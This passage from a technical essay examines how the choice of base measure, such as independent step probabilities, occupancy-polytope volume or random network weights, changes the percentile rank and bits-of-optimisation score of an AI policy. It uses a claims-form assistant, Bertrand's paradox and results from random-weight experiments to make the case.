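Both descriptions cover the same behaviours. *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods* (2022) states that policies and points of the polytope match one to one if every policy visits every state with positive probability. For the claims form, only extreme policies fail this condition, such as those that always get page 1 wrong and so never reach page 2. These policies have no volume in either description, so they don't affect the rank.

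The difference is easy to see with a two-page form. The possible values of the page probabilities p₁ and p₂ fill a square. For the occupancies, we can plot the probability of reaching page 2, which is p₁, on the horizontal axis and the probability of completing the form, which is p₁p₂, on the vertical axis. These fill a triangle, because the form can't be completed more often than page 2 is reached. Each vertical line in the square has length 1, and in the triangle it shrinks to length p₁. The left edge of the square, where p₁ is 0, shrinks to a single point, because an assistant that never reaches page 2 behaves the same whatever it would have done there. The half of the square where p₁ is below 1/2 becomes only a quarter of the triangle.

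With ten pages, the squeezing happens once for every page after the first. A policy's weight by volume, relative to independent page probabilities, is

10! · p₁⁹ · p₂⁸ · p₃⁷ · … · p₉.

The powers come from multiplying the probabilities of reaching each page. The chance of getting page 1 right, p₁, is a factor in the probability of reaching each of the nine later pages, so it appears nine times. The factor 10! (10 × 9 × … × 1, or 3,628,800) makes the total weight 1.

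This formula also gives a simple way to draw policies uniformly from the polytope. p₁ is the largest of ten random numbers between 0 and 1, p₂ is the largest of nine, and so on, until p₁₀ is a single random number. On average, p₁ is 10/11 and p₁₀ is 1/2. Policies with p₁ below 1/2 fill half of the cube but only 1/1,024 of the polytope. So the typical policy in the polytope is fairly good at filling in the form, at least on the early pages, and an assistant that succeeds 10% of the time is only a little above average.

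### Converting between step probabilities and volume

The same conversion exists for tasks in which the AI can return to earlier states. Write ρ(s) for the visit frequency of state s, which is the sum of its occupancies over all actions, and A for the number of actions in each state. Let γ be the discount factor, the number below 1 by which each further step multiplies the value of a reward. Let P be the policy's transition matrix, which lists the probability of moving from each state to each other state. Relative to independent uniform step probabilities, occupancy volume then gives a policy a weight proportional to

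∏ₛ ρ(s)^(A−1) / det(I − γP),

where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant, the factor by which a matrix multiplies volumes.

To compare two base measures, we need to know how much each tiny region of policies stretches or shrinks when we describe it in terms of occupancies. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains the general rule for such changes of coordinates. Density is probability per unit of length, area or volume, so if a new description doubles a region's volume, the density there halves.

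Suppose we raise the probability of one action in state s by a small amount ε and lower the probability of another by the same amount. If the AI kept visiting every state as often as before, the occupancies of the two actions would each change by ρ(s)ε. For a state the AI visits 1% of the time, that is one hundredth of the change in probability. Probability can shift among A actions in A − 1 independent ways, so the region's volume is multiplied by ρ(s)^(A−1). Multiplying these factors across all states gives the product in the formula.

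But the AI doesn't keep visiting every state as often as before, because a different action now can lead to different states later. Müller and Montúfar calculate the full effect. They multiply the direct change by the matrix (I − γPᵀ)⁻¹, where Pᵀ is the transition matrix with rows and columns swapped. Here the matrix runs over pairs of states and actions, but det(I − γP) is the same as for states alone. This inverse is equal to the endless sum

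I + γPᵀ + γ²(Pᵀ)² + …,

whose terms are the direct change, its effect one step later, its effect two steps later, and so on. Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, write the same effect using the successor representation, a table of how often the AI will visit each state and take each action there, given where it starts.

The matrix multiplies volume by 1/det(I − γP) on the space of all possible changes, but we need its effect only on the changes that a policy can make, those in which the probabilities in every state still add up to 1. The matrix M = I − γPᵀ undoes the knock-on effects. If we apply M to any change in occupancies and add up the result over the actions in one state, we get the change in the time spent in that state, minus the discounted change in the flow into it. The policy does not appear in this sum, because its action probabilities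 in each state add up to 1.

The part of M that deals with the totals for each state is the same for every policy, so it contributes a constant factor to det M. The remaining part converts changes in occupancies into changes in step probabilities, and its determinant must therefore be proportional to det M. Going from step probabilities to occupancies uses the inverse, whose determinant has det(I − γP) in the denominator.

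In a task without loops, the divisor is constant. If every step moves the AI forward, we can number the states so that P is zero on and below its diagonal, apart from a 1 for each state where the task has ended. The determinant is then a power of 1 − γ, whatever the policy. In the claims task, discounting also multiplies the visit frequency of each page by a fixed factor, which cancels when we compare policies. This leaves only the probabilities of reaching each page, as in the formula with 10!.

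Loops can change a rank a great deal. Suppose the assistant is on hold with an airline, and every minute it either stays on the line, with probability p, or hangs up. Nadia wants it to stay, and its p is 0.9. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the assistant's rank is 90%. With a discount factor of 0.9, the visit frequency of the "on hold" state is proportional to 1/(1 − 0.9p), and the determinant contributes the same factor, so a policy's weight by volume is proportional to 1/(1 − 0.9p)². Policies that nearly always stay on the line get up to a hundred times the weight of one that hangs up at once, and the assistant's rank falls to 47%.

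Because of the exponent A − 1, choices nobody cares about can also change the rank. Suppose that after completing a claim, the assistant tells Nadia either "Done" or "All finished", and she doesn't mind which. This adds a state with two actions that the AI reaches only when it succeeds, so every policy's weight is multiplied by its success rate. Better policies then count for more, and the assistant's rank by volume drops from 65.1% to 30.3%. If it instead chooses between two apologies after a failed claim, its rank rises to 68.6%. (These figures leave out discounting.) With independent step probabilities, the rank stays at 99.985% in both cases, because the new choice is independent of the ones that determine success.

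The rank also depends on whether the polytope uses discounted occupancies or long-run averages. Suppose Nadia has a steady supply of receipts, so the assistant starts a new claim as soon as the last one succeeds or fails. The long-run share of time spent on a page is the probability of reaching it divided by the average number of pages per claim. This division shrinks the regions where claims run long, so policies that fail early get more weight than before. Ranked by the share of claims that succeed, the same assistant now beats

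1 − ∏ⱼ 0.9j/(0.9j + 1) ≈ 92.7%

of the policies, with j running from 1 to 10. So "by volume of the occupancy polytope" isn't a complete description of a base measure until someone says how to count time.

### Any rank is possible

With one shared probability p, changing how we describe the policies can give the assistant any rank between 0 and 1. Suppose we draw the success rate p¹⁰ uniformly instead of p. The set of policies is the same, but the assistant now ranks at 10%, because success rates below 10% make up a tenth of the range from 0 to 1. Drawing p³ uniformly gives a rank of 50.1%. In general, drawing pᵏ uniformly gives a rank of 10^(−k/10), which takes every value between 0 and 1 as k varies over the positive numbers.

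If a policy is neither the best nor the worst for the person, then for any rank t strictly between 0 and 1, some base measure gives the policy that rank while still giving positive weight to every region of the feasible set.

The proof starts with any base measure that gives every region of the set positive weight. Let r be the policy's rank by that measure. Since some policy is strictly worse and returns change smoothly, a small region of policies around that one is worse too. This region has positive weight, so r is above 0. Likewise, a region of better policies has positive weight, so r is below 1. Multiplying the weight of all the worse policies by t/r, and the weight of all the others by (1 − t)/(1 − r), gives the two groups total weights of t and 1 − t. The total is still 1, and the policy's rank is t. Both multipliers are positive, so every region still has positive weight.

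Mild adjustments to the occupancy-volume weights bring the claims assistant's rank to 50%, multiplying the weight of the worse policies by 0.77 and the weight of the rest by 1.43. Lowering the rank to 1% takes factors of 0.015 and 2.84.

Requiring a uniform measure does not restrict the rank unless the coordinates that describe the policies are fixed first, because a measure is uniform only relative to a description. *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (2019) gives a recipe that turns any well-behaved distribution into a uniform one. It replaces each coordinate in turn with the probability of drawing a lower value, given the coordinates before it. The new coordinates are uniform on a cube, and the policies themselves are unchanged. The measure above may seem rigged because its weights jump at exactly the return that the assistant achieves, but the jump is easy to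 smooth out while keeping the rank at t. Every rank strictly between 0 and 1 therefore comes from uniform weights in some smooth description.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved a similar result about Legg–Hutter intelligence, a well-known measure of intelligence. This measure is the average reward that a policy earns across all computable environments, with more weight on environments that a short program can describe. A program's length depends on the programming language (strictly, on the universal Turing machine). Changing the language changes the length of the shortest program for anything by at most a constant, so one might expect the scores to be fairly stable.

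A policy's score can change greatly with the language used to describe environments. Leike and Hutter show that for any computable policy, including "do nothing", there is a language in which its score is as close as we like to the highest possible. This language has a very short program for an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the policy, but never gives any reward after the first departure from it. They also show that AIXI, an idealised agent with the highest possible score in its own language, can score close to zero in another. In that language, the environment with the very short program never gives any reward if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and gives the maximum reward for ever if it starts with any other.

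Leike and Hutter assign weights to environments, while a base measure assigns them to policies, so neither result follows from the other. But in both cases, giving everything some positive weight barely constrains the score. Leike and Hutter consider their own languages unnatural, and a measure built to give a policy a rank of 1% is unnatural too. Ruling out unnatural measures doesn't help much with the claims assistant, though, because somebody might choose any of the measures in the table without trying to rig the result, and the ranks they give already range from 65.1% to 99.985%.

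### A limit for similar measures

If two base measures are similar, there is a limit to how much the AI's rank can differ between them. Suppose that every group of policies has a share under measure ν that is at most c times its share under measure μ. This bound then applies to the group of policies at least as good as the AI's. Each bit of optimisation halves that group's share, so switching from μ to ν can lower the AI's score by at most log₂ c bits.

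We can find c by comparing weights at each point, without checking every possible group. A group's weight is the sum of the weights of its parts, so the ratio for the whole group can't be larger than the largest ratio at any point within it. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) states that the largest ratio over groups equals the largest ratio of densities. Information theorists call the logarithm of this ratio the Rényi divergence of infinite order. For a finite or countable list of policies, c is the largest ratio between the two weights of any single policy, as *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) notes.

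For the claims form, μ is the measure with independent page probabilities and ν is occupancy volume. The density of ν relative to μ is 10! · p₁⁹ · p₂⁸ · … · p₉, which is largest when every page probability is 1. So c is 10!, and switching from μ to ν can remove at most log₂ 3,628,800 bits, or about 21.8.

The assistant loses about 11.2 bits, going from 12.7 bits by independent page probabilities to 1.5 bits by volume. The loss is below the bound because the ratio comes close to 10! only for nearly perfect policies, and most of the policies that beat a 10% success rate are far from perfect. The ratio averages about 2,400 across all the policies that beat 10%, so their share grows by that factor. Better assistants lose more, with a loss of 18.0 bits at a 50% success rate and 21.7 bits, almost the full amount, at 99%.

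Losing that many bits may barely change the rank. The assistant that succeeds 50% of the time goes from a rank of 99.9999996% to 99.9%, and most people would call both "nearly all policies". The assistant that succeeds 10% of the time loses fewer bits but falls from 99.985% to 65.1%. The bound is therefore most reassuring when the number of bits is large compared with log₂ c. If an AI has 40 bits by one measure and c is a thousand, it has at least 30 bits by the other, so at most one policy in a billion is as good. If it starts with 8 bits, the bound doesn't rule out losing all of them.

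The bound also applies in only one direction. No finite c works when we switch from occupancy volume back to independent page probabilities, because policies that nearly always fail on the first page have almost no weight by volume. This makes no difference for Nadia, since the share of better policies shrinks in that switch. But for a rival who wants her claims to fail, the policies that fail early are the good ones, and their share can grow by any factor.

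To limit how far the rank can move in either direction, we need each measure to be at most c times the other. *Simulation of Random Variables under Rényi Divergence Measures of All Orders* (2018) uses a two-sided version of the divergence for this, which also has the same value whether we compare points or groups. If c is 2, for example, a rank of 99% by one measure must be between 98% and 99.5% by the other. A rank of 50% could change more, to anywhere from 25% to 75%.

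Few natural pairs of measures are that close, and the gap tends to grow with the length of the task. For a form with a hundred pages, c is 100!, and the bound is about 525 bits. An assistant that gets 10% of those claims through would lose more than 390 bits by switching from independent page probabilities to volume.

We could avoid this by accepting only measures that are close to some agreed reference. Leike and Hutter consider a similar requirement for programming languages, that a short program can translate each language into the other. A translation program of b bits changes the weight of any environment by a factor of at most about 2ᵇ, so the requirement works much like a limit on c. They object that someone would still have to choose a reference language. The same objection applies to base measures, since a small c guarantees similar ranks only among measures near the reference, which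 someone also has to choose.

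## How do randomly chosen policies perform in experiments?

Researchers usually create a random policy by assigning random weights (adjustable numbers) to a neural network that turns observations into actions. This also determines the base measure, since each group of policies then counts in proportion to how often random weights produce it.

In 2001, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio showed that guessing network weights at random could solve some popular test problems. Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020), in *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, applied the idea to five standard control tasks. For each task and each of several network designs, they drew 10,000 random networks, ran each one 20 times without training, and averaged its total reward.

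In CartPole, a controller must balance a pole on a moving cart. More than 3% of the simplest networks, linear ones with no hidden layers, solved it. At that rate, guessing finds a working controller after about 33 tries on average. The other tasks were harder. The table shows the 99.9th percentile score for networks with two hidden layers. Only about ten of the 10,000 networks scored higher. Bias terms are constants added to the input of each unit in a network.

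| Task | Score that counts as solved | 99.9th percentile, no bias terms | 99.9th percentile, with bias terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| Acrobot | −60 | −81.4 | −81.5 |
| Pendulum | −140 | −939.5 | −969.3 |
| MountainCar | −110 | −149.2 | −200 |
| Continuous MountainCar | 90 | 73.5 | 0 |

### What "better than 99.9% of policies" means here

In continuous MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the controller chooses how hard to push. Without bias terms, the 99.9th percentile score is 73.5 for networks with two hidden layers but only 4.1 for networks with one. With bias terms, that score is 0 for both.

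A controller that averages 10, far below the 90 that counts as solving the task, would beat 99.9% of the random networks in three of these four designs. In the fourth, which has two hidden layers and no bias terms, it would need to score more than 73.5 to beat the same share.

Networks with bias terms can do everything that networks without them can, because the bias terms can be set to zero. Good controllers still exist among them, and the best one with two hidden layers scored 74.2, but they are rarer than one in a thousand. Most random networks fail at this task even without bias terms, and adding them makes successful networks rarer still.

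The percentiles are rough, since each depends on about ten networks. But the effect of bias terms is unlikely to be a fluke, because it also appears in the other version of MountainCar. There, the 99.9th percentile with bias terms is −200, the lowest possible score, so a controller that reaches the top even occasionally beats at least 99.9% of the networks. In CartPole, at least one network in a thousand gets the maximum score, so even a perfect controller can't beat more than 99.9% of them if ties don't count.

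### A choice that hardly mattered

Oller and colleagues also found that their results barely changed when they drew the weights from a uniform distribution instead of a Gaussian (bell curve) one. This is evidence that some changes of base measure make little difference in practice.

This agreement is a fact about these networks and tasks, and the limit on how far a rank can move between similar measures does not guarantee it. If both distributions have variance 1, the uniform density is up to 3.24 times the Gaussian density for a single weight. For the 28 weights of a two-layer continuous MountainCar network without bias terms, the ratio can reach 3.24²⁸, so the limit would allow a loss of about 47 bits.

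In the simplest networks, this is partly because only the proportions between the weights matter, and the two distributions produce broadly similar proportions. A linear network without bias terms that chooses among separate actions takes the one with the largest output, so doubling all its weights doesn't change its choice. In networks with hidden layers, the size of the weights can matter too, because larger weights give units larger inputs, which push them to the flat end of their response curve. Oller and colleagues didn't need to adjust the size of the weights, but they warn that it may be critical for other applications and larger networks.

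The two distributions are also similar. Both draw every weight independently, centre it on zero, and use the same network design. The experiment didn't compare either with volume in the occupancy polytope, which weights policies by a quite different rule.

### When almost everything ranks near 100%

In a long task, a random policy has many chances to go wrong, so almost every random policy may be useless. On the ten-page claims form, for example, an assistant that failed nine times out of ten still beat 99.985% of policies, assuming success on each page was independent. If only one policy in a million achieves anything, every policy that does ranks above 99.9999% of all policies, whether it barely works or is nearly perfect. A high rank is then weak evidence of how well the AI performs.

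Bits of optimisation make the differences visible again because they spread out the ranks at the top of the scale. If one policy in a billion is at least as good as assistant A, and one in a trillion is at least as good as assistant B, then B scores about 10 bits higher. Adding useless policies to the feasible set raises both scores equally, so the difference stays the same.

However, the lead doesn't measure how much better B is for the person. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out that the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. If the three are equally likely by default, that score is 0.58 bits in both cases. Similarly, B's extra 10 bits might reflect a large improvement in service or a tiny one that is hard to find.

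Large numbers of bits are also hard to measure. If none of 10,000 random networks does as well as a trained one, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 would. That implies at least 11.7 bits but gives no upper bound. The problem is worse for harder tasks. *Policy Information Capacity* (2021) extended random sampling from the classic control tasks to simulated robots, but it measured a task's difficulty mainly by how well learning algorithms do, not by random search.

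### The share of weight space around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated how likely random weights are to land near a trained network and behave almost exactly like it. The probability they estimated is far too small to measure by sampling.

Their method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the network's predictions have changed by a set amount. It repeats this in many directions and uses the distances to calculate the size of the region within that limit. The region's size is its probability under the distribution of random weights from which training starts. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, the limit was an average of 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities.

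The estimated probability is one in 1 followed by 360 million zeros. This is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits for each of the model's 31 million weights.

The true probability is probably higher than this estimate, perhaps much higher. In a space with 31 million dimensions, a region's volume depends on how far it extends in each direction, raised to the power of 31 million. Extending 1% further in a direction therefore multiplies that direction's contribution by a number with about 134,000 digits. A few directions in which the region extends very far can make up almost all of its volume, and a random sample is likely to miss them. Scherlis and Belrose partly correct for this by sampling more often in directions where predictions change slowly, but they say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth.

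The result also depends on how much change the method permits, because the estimated volume grows roughly as the permitted change raised to the power of half the number of weights. Permitting a hundred times as much change would multiply the probability by a number with 31 million zeros, but the probability would still be only one in a number with about 329 million zeros.

The model's score in bits of optimisation depends on the share of all networks that are at least as good as the model, including those that behave differently or lie elsewhere in weight space, so 1.2 billion is not that score. Some of these networks are easy to count. Reordering a thousand units in a hidden layer, for example, gives 1000! networks with identical behaviour, but counting them all would lower the total by only about 8,500 bits. Nobody knows how much the networks with different but equally good behaviour would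 lower it.

A rare behaviour isn't necessarily a good one. Scherlis and Belrose compared a normal image classifier with one they had trained to do badly on certain held-out images. The second network took up a smaller share of weight space, so it had more bits by this measure, even though it did worse on new images.

Plain volume wouldn't work as a base measure here without a preferred range of weights. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by it doesn't change a network's behaviour. The same behaviour therefore occurs at weight settings arbitrarily far apart, and the region around a trained network may have infinite volume. A Gaussian distribution keeps the total finite, but someone has to choose its centre and spread.

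### Leaving out the useless networks

Comparing a trained network only with others that have learned the same examples might avoid saturation. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) does this for networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The smallest network in the paper has 75,958 weights, so it has 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible versions, too many to search by random sampling.

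The researchers used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which changes a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. The algorithm is less likely to accept a change that leads to a combination with a high estimate, so it also reaches rare combinations. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates show how common each one is relative to the others. The longest run took 645 hours.

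With 30 training images of handwritten digits, a typical network that classified all of them correctly got 28.5% of new images right. Networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, averaged 58.7%. With 600 training images, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%. The gap also shrank in most of the other comparisons, but for a deeper network it grew from 8.3 points with 300 images to 12.6 points with 600.

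A trained network may therefore still rank near 100% in this much stricter comparison. The number of networks falls off rapidly away from the typical accuracy, so a lead of 30 points probably puts the trained network ahead of nearly all the others. Pakman and colleagues didn't measure that rank directly, because they estimated the numbers only within a range of about 10 percentage points. They also found that the numbers fall off faster with more training data, so a smaller lead in accuracy doesn't necessarily mean a lower rank. With much larger training sets, however, the lead may disappear. They cite work by Yang and colleagues in which the typical network that fits the data often does as well as a trained one, or better.

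### Random changes to a trained model

Random weights give very different results when the draw is centred on a trained model instead of on zero. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) added small random changes to the weights of Qwen2.5 language models and tested 500 altered copies of each. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, no copy of the smallest model (0.5 billion weights) matched the original, while 64% of the copies of the largest (32 billion) did at least as well as theirs. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the share rose from 8% for the smallest model to 60% for the largest.

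The smallest model ranks at 100% among its altered copies on GSM8K and the largest at 36%, although the largest is much more capable. This rank measures how easily small random changes can produce a copy that matches or beats the model, not how good the model is. It also depends on the size of the changes, since large enough ones would ruin the copies of any model and bring its rank to nearly 100%.

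Some of the copies that did at least as well were probably lucky. The models sampled their answers at random, so a change with no effect would still match or beat the original about half the time. But Gan and Isola found that larger models had a greater share of copies that improved accuracy by at least 5%, which is harder to explain by luck. Some of the improvement was superficial. When they combined the best copies of a 3-billion-weight model, more of the gain on GSM8K came from putting answers in the required format than from solving more problems.

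In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) made 300 altered copies of each of 18 models and kept the 20 that scored highest. They then tested those copies on new questions to check whether the high scores were due to luck. On GSM8K, 12 of the 18 models had copies that still beat the original, but on average only a fifth of the selected copies did.

Gröger and colleagues also tried nine other behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input. For each one, they measured how far they could vary an adjustment to the model's internal activity before the model stopped producing the behaviour. Random changes to the weights never produced a lasting improvement in the quarter of cases with the least room for variation, but they did in 17% of the cases with the most room.

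A model's rank among its altered copies can also differ between stakeholders. Gan and Isola found that the changes that help most with one task tend to hurt performance on others, and that this specialisation increases with model size. So a copy that is better for someone doing arithmetic may be worse for someone doing chemistry.

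## Is this the old paradox of the principle of indifference?

Any base measure spreads its weight evenly under some description of the policies and unevenly under others, and nothing in the policies themselves seems to favour one description. Philosophers of probability have argued since the nineteenth century about a similar puzzle over the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing we know favours one over another.

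With a die, the principle looks harmless. There are six faces and no reason to expect one more than another, so each gets 1/6. Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, explains what changes when the possibilities form a continuum, such as the numbers between 2 and 4. Giving every exact value the same probability gets us nowhere, because that probability would have to be zero. Instead, we give equal probability to intervals of equal length. But then we need a way of measuring groups of possibilities before we can be indifferent between groups of the same size. If λ(A) is the size of group A and λ(X) is the size of the whole set, the probability of A is

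P(A) = λ(A)/λ(X),

and the principle doesn't supply λ.

### Chords and cubes

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the best-known example in 1888. He asked how likely a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If the circle has radius 1, that side is √3, or about 1.73, and a chord is longer than this exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre.

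We could put one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and choose the other end evenly around the circle. The corners cut the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is long enough if it ends on the far one, so the probability is 1/3. Or we could choose a direction for the chord and then its distance from the centre, evenly between 0 and 1, which gives 1/2. Or we could choose the chord's midpoint evenly over the area of the disc. The chord is then long enough if its midpoint falls in an inner disc with half the radius and a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

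A circle looks the same from every direction, so only the chord's distance from the centre, d, matters to the answer. Choosing the distance at random makes d uniform, choosing the midpoint at random makes d² uniform, and choosing the ends at random makes the angle whose cosine is d uniform between 0° and 90°. A distance below 1/2 corresponds to an angle above 60°, the top third of that range.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen imagined a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If we are indifferent about side length, the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is 1/2. But a cube has a side of at most 1 cm exactly when each face has an area of at most 1 cm², out of a possible 4 cm², and when its volume is at most 1 cm³, out of a possible 8 cm³. Indifference about face area therefore gives a probability of 1/4, and indifference about volume gives 1/8.

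| | Chord problem | Cube factory | Claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What we draw | a chord | a cube | a policy |
| Possible descriptions | ends, distance, midpoint | side, face, volume | page probabilities, endings, occupancies |
| What we ask | is it longer than the triangle's side? | is its side at most 1 cm? | is it worse for Nadia? |
| Answers | 1/3, 1/2, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 65.1% to 99.985% |

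The claims assistant example matches the cube factory almost exactly. If the assistant gets each page right with the same probability p, it completes a three-page form with probability p³, the volume of a cube with side p. It completes the ten-page form with probability p¹⁰, the volume of a ten-dimensional cube with side p.

Bertrand thought the paradox arose because choosing at random among infinitely many cases isn't a definite instruction. This diagnosis seems too narrow. In the claims form example, the deterministic policies and the possible endings are both finite in number, yet weighting the policies equally gives the assistant a different rank from weighting the endings equally.

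Shackel gives a better diagnosis. A chord is a set of points, not a single point, so we can't measure a group of chords directly. We have to match each chord with a point, such as its midpoint, and measure the length or area that those points cover. There are infinitely many ways to do the matching, and Shackel expects that for any probability from 0 to 1, at least one of them would produce it. Policies have the same problem, because a policy is a rule, and we measure a group of policies by matching each one with a point in a cube, a polytope or a space of network weights.

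Shackel does think one of Bertrand's answers can be rejected. The midpoint method matches every diameter with the same point, the centre, so the diameters together get probability zero, although there is one for every direction. This kind of test would be useful here, since the occupancy polytope also maps many policies to one point (all those that never reach page 2, for example). But the test seems to rule out too much, because the diameters get probability zero by all three methods. If we choose the distance evenly, the probability that it is exactly 0 is zero, and if we choose the ends evenly, so is the probability that they are exactly opposite each other.

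### Several questions or one?

Louis Marinoff argued in 1994 that Bertrand had asked several questions at once. One can produce the chord by a procedure on the circle, outside it or inside it, and each procedure defines a problem with a definite answer. Marinoff identified seven such questions and allowed that there might be infinitely many. On this view there is no paradox, because different questions may have different answers.

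Van Fraassen had already objected to this kind of reply. The principle of indifference was supposed to turn an incomplete description into a definite problem, so we no longer need it if somebody has to tell us which quantity is uniform. Shackel adds that Bertrand's question makes sense as it stands. "How can I get to the bank?" poses two problems if we don't know whether the speaker means a riverside or a place that lends money. Once we know it is the riverside, the question poses one problem, even if many routes lead there. Shackel thinks that we similarly know what Bertrand is asking, and that not knowing how somebody chose the chord is the kind of ignorance the principle is supposed to handle.

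Marinoff's reply works better for ranks than for chords. "What share of the possible policies is worse?" is incomplete without a base measure, just as "Which city is bigger?" is incomplete until we specify population or area. Few people find it paradoxical that one city has more inhabitants and another covers more ground. A rank reported with its base measure is a definite claim. Van Fraassen's complaint still applies to anyone who hoped that the principle of indifference would choose the measure.

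The opposite reply is that Bertrand's problem has a single right answer. The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued in 1973 that it is 1/2, because the answer shouldn't depend on the circle's size or position. Shackel objects that Jaynes's argument solves the problem of straws thrown onto a circle, which is only one way of choosing a chord.

We could also treat the choice of measure as one more thing we are ignorant about and average over the candidates, but Shackel argues that this approach, which he calls meta-indifference, fails because the average needs weights too. Choosing those weights raises the same problem one level up. For example, the claims assistant's five ranks average 87.1%, but adding a sixth measure, the one that makes the success rate p¹⁰ uniform and gives a rank of 10%, lowers the average to 74.2%. Nobody has a complete list of reasonable measures, or a rule for telling when two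 entries are versions of the same idea.

Shackel concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form, but admits that nobody has proved there can't be a better argument for a single answer. People who define probability as frequency avoid the problem. They would find the chance that a bird flying over a round flower bed makes a long crossing by counting how often it happens. Similarly, in the experiments with random networks, a rank among networks drawn by a stated recipe is a well-defined frequency, but this doesn't explain why Nadia should care about that recipe.

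### Keeping a set of measures

If nothing favours one measure over another, perhaps we shouldn't choose. Some philosophers hold that a person with very little evidence should have a set of probabilities instead of a single one, an approach called imprecise probability. Such a person would say only that the probability that the next cube has a side of at most 1 cm is between 1/8 and 1/2.

A rank then becomes an interval. Its lower end is the smallest rank that any measure in the set gives the policy, and its upper end is the largest. With the five measures for the claims form, the assistant's interval runs from 65.1% to 99.985%. Adding mixtures of these measures wouldn't widen it. If a mixture puts weight w on measure μ and 1 − w on measure ν, the policy's rank is

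w · rank_μ(π) + (1 − w) · rank_ν(π),

which always lies between the two original ranks.

The set can't include every measure. Even measures that give some weight to every region can put almost any policy at any rank, so the interval would stretch from 0 to 1 and we would learn nothing. Somebody still has to decide which measures to leave out, but this is easier than picking a single measure, because a doubtful candidate can stay in if we accept a wider interval.

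An interval can settle a question if it lies entirely on one side of the relevant threshold. The claims assistant ranks above half of the possible policies on all five measures, but above 99% of them on only two. Ranking above half is a modest result, since an assistant that fails nine claims out of ten can do that.

Comparisons between two policies often survive when the separate intervals look useless. Consider a second assistant that gets 20% of claims through.

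| Base measure | Rank at 10% success | Rank at 20% success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform page probabilities | 99.985% | 99.9992% |
| One uniform probability shared by all pages | 79.4% | 85.1% |
| Volume of the occupancy polytope | 65.1% | 89.3% |

The intervals, 65.1% to 99.985% and 85.1% to 99.9992%, overlap considerably, but the second assistant ranks higher in every row. It could never rank lower, because any policy that is worse for Nadia than the first assistant is also worse for her than the second. Comparing only the ends of the intervals misses this, so the ranks have to be compared one measure at a time.

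Some comparisons between people also hold when the measure changes. By area, the equal split among three restaurants ranks at 4/9 for a person with one dislike and at 5/9 for a person with one favourite. If we count only the three policies that always order from the same place, the ranks are 1/3 and 2/3. Both ranks for the person with the dislike are lower than both ranks for the person with the favourite. Other measures could reverse this, for example one that puts nearly all its weight on policies that divide the orders equally between two restaurants.

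Even a guarantee for many people can still hold in a weaker form. By volume, the centroid of the occupancy polytope ranks at 1/e or higher for everybody. Suppose we keep every measure that gives each group of policies between half and twice its share by volume. Then under each of these measures, the policies that a given person finds worse than the centroid have a share of at least 1/(2e), or about 0.18. This guarantee is low, but it holds for any number of people with any preferences.

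### What a stipulation can do

A probability for the next cube is a belief about the factory, and the cubes it makes can show that belief to be wrong. Three people might start out indifferent about side length, face area and volume respectively. If they are willing to learn from what they see, their forecasts will be close together after a thousand cubes. Nadia could likewise watch the assistant handle a thousand claims and learn its success rate very well, but she would be no closer to knowing whether it ranks at 65.1% or 99.985%, because those figures differ only in how they count policies that nobody is following.

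One reaction is relief, because if a base measure isn't a belief, it can't be false, and people are free to stipulate it. The heptathlon's scoring tables, which convert seconds and metres into points, determine how much a faster 800 metres is worth against a longer jump. Athletes can accept these tables without thinking that anyone discovered the correct conversion. A base measure could have the same standing if people agreed on it in advance and used the same one for everybody. This would at least stop a company from choosing the measure that makes its product look best.

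But the measure we stipulate can greatly change which policy the ranks favor. Suppose Ana and Ben share an assistant that orders lunch, and Ana likes the Thai restaurant while Ben likes the Greek one. A policy is the probability p of ordering Thai. Ana's rank for it is the share of policies with a lower p, and Ben's is the share with a higher p. To make the lower of their two ranks as high as possible, we have to choose the median policy, which has equal shares on each side. When p is uniform, the median is 0.5, so each gets their preferred restaurant about half the time. When p² is uniform, the median is 0.71, so the assistant orders Thai about five days out of seven. Other measures could put the median anywhere between 0 and 1.

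So whoever chooses the base measure chooses how often Ana and Ben each get the lunch they want. With two people and one number, they would notice any favouritism at once. In a problem with hundreds of states, a measure might favour one group just as strongly without anyone intending it or being able to tell. Ben also can't appeal to evidence against the measure, as he could against a bad forecast by Ana. He can only argue that the measure is unfair to him, which isn't an argument about probability.

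The difficulty therefore seems milder than Bertrand's when a rank only describes how well an AI does for one person. Stating a convention is then enough to give the figure a meaning, and readers can discount the figure if the convention is poor. The difficulty seems worse than Bertrand's when someone uses ranks to decide between people, because they may never agree on the weights, whereas missing facts about cubes can be found out.

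### A precedent from moral uncertainty

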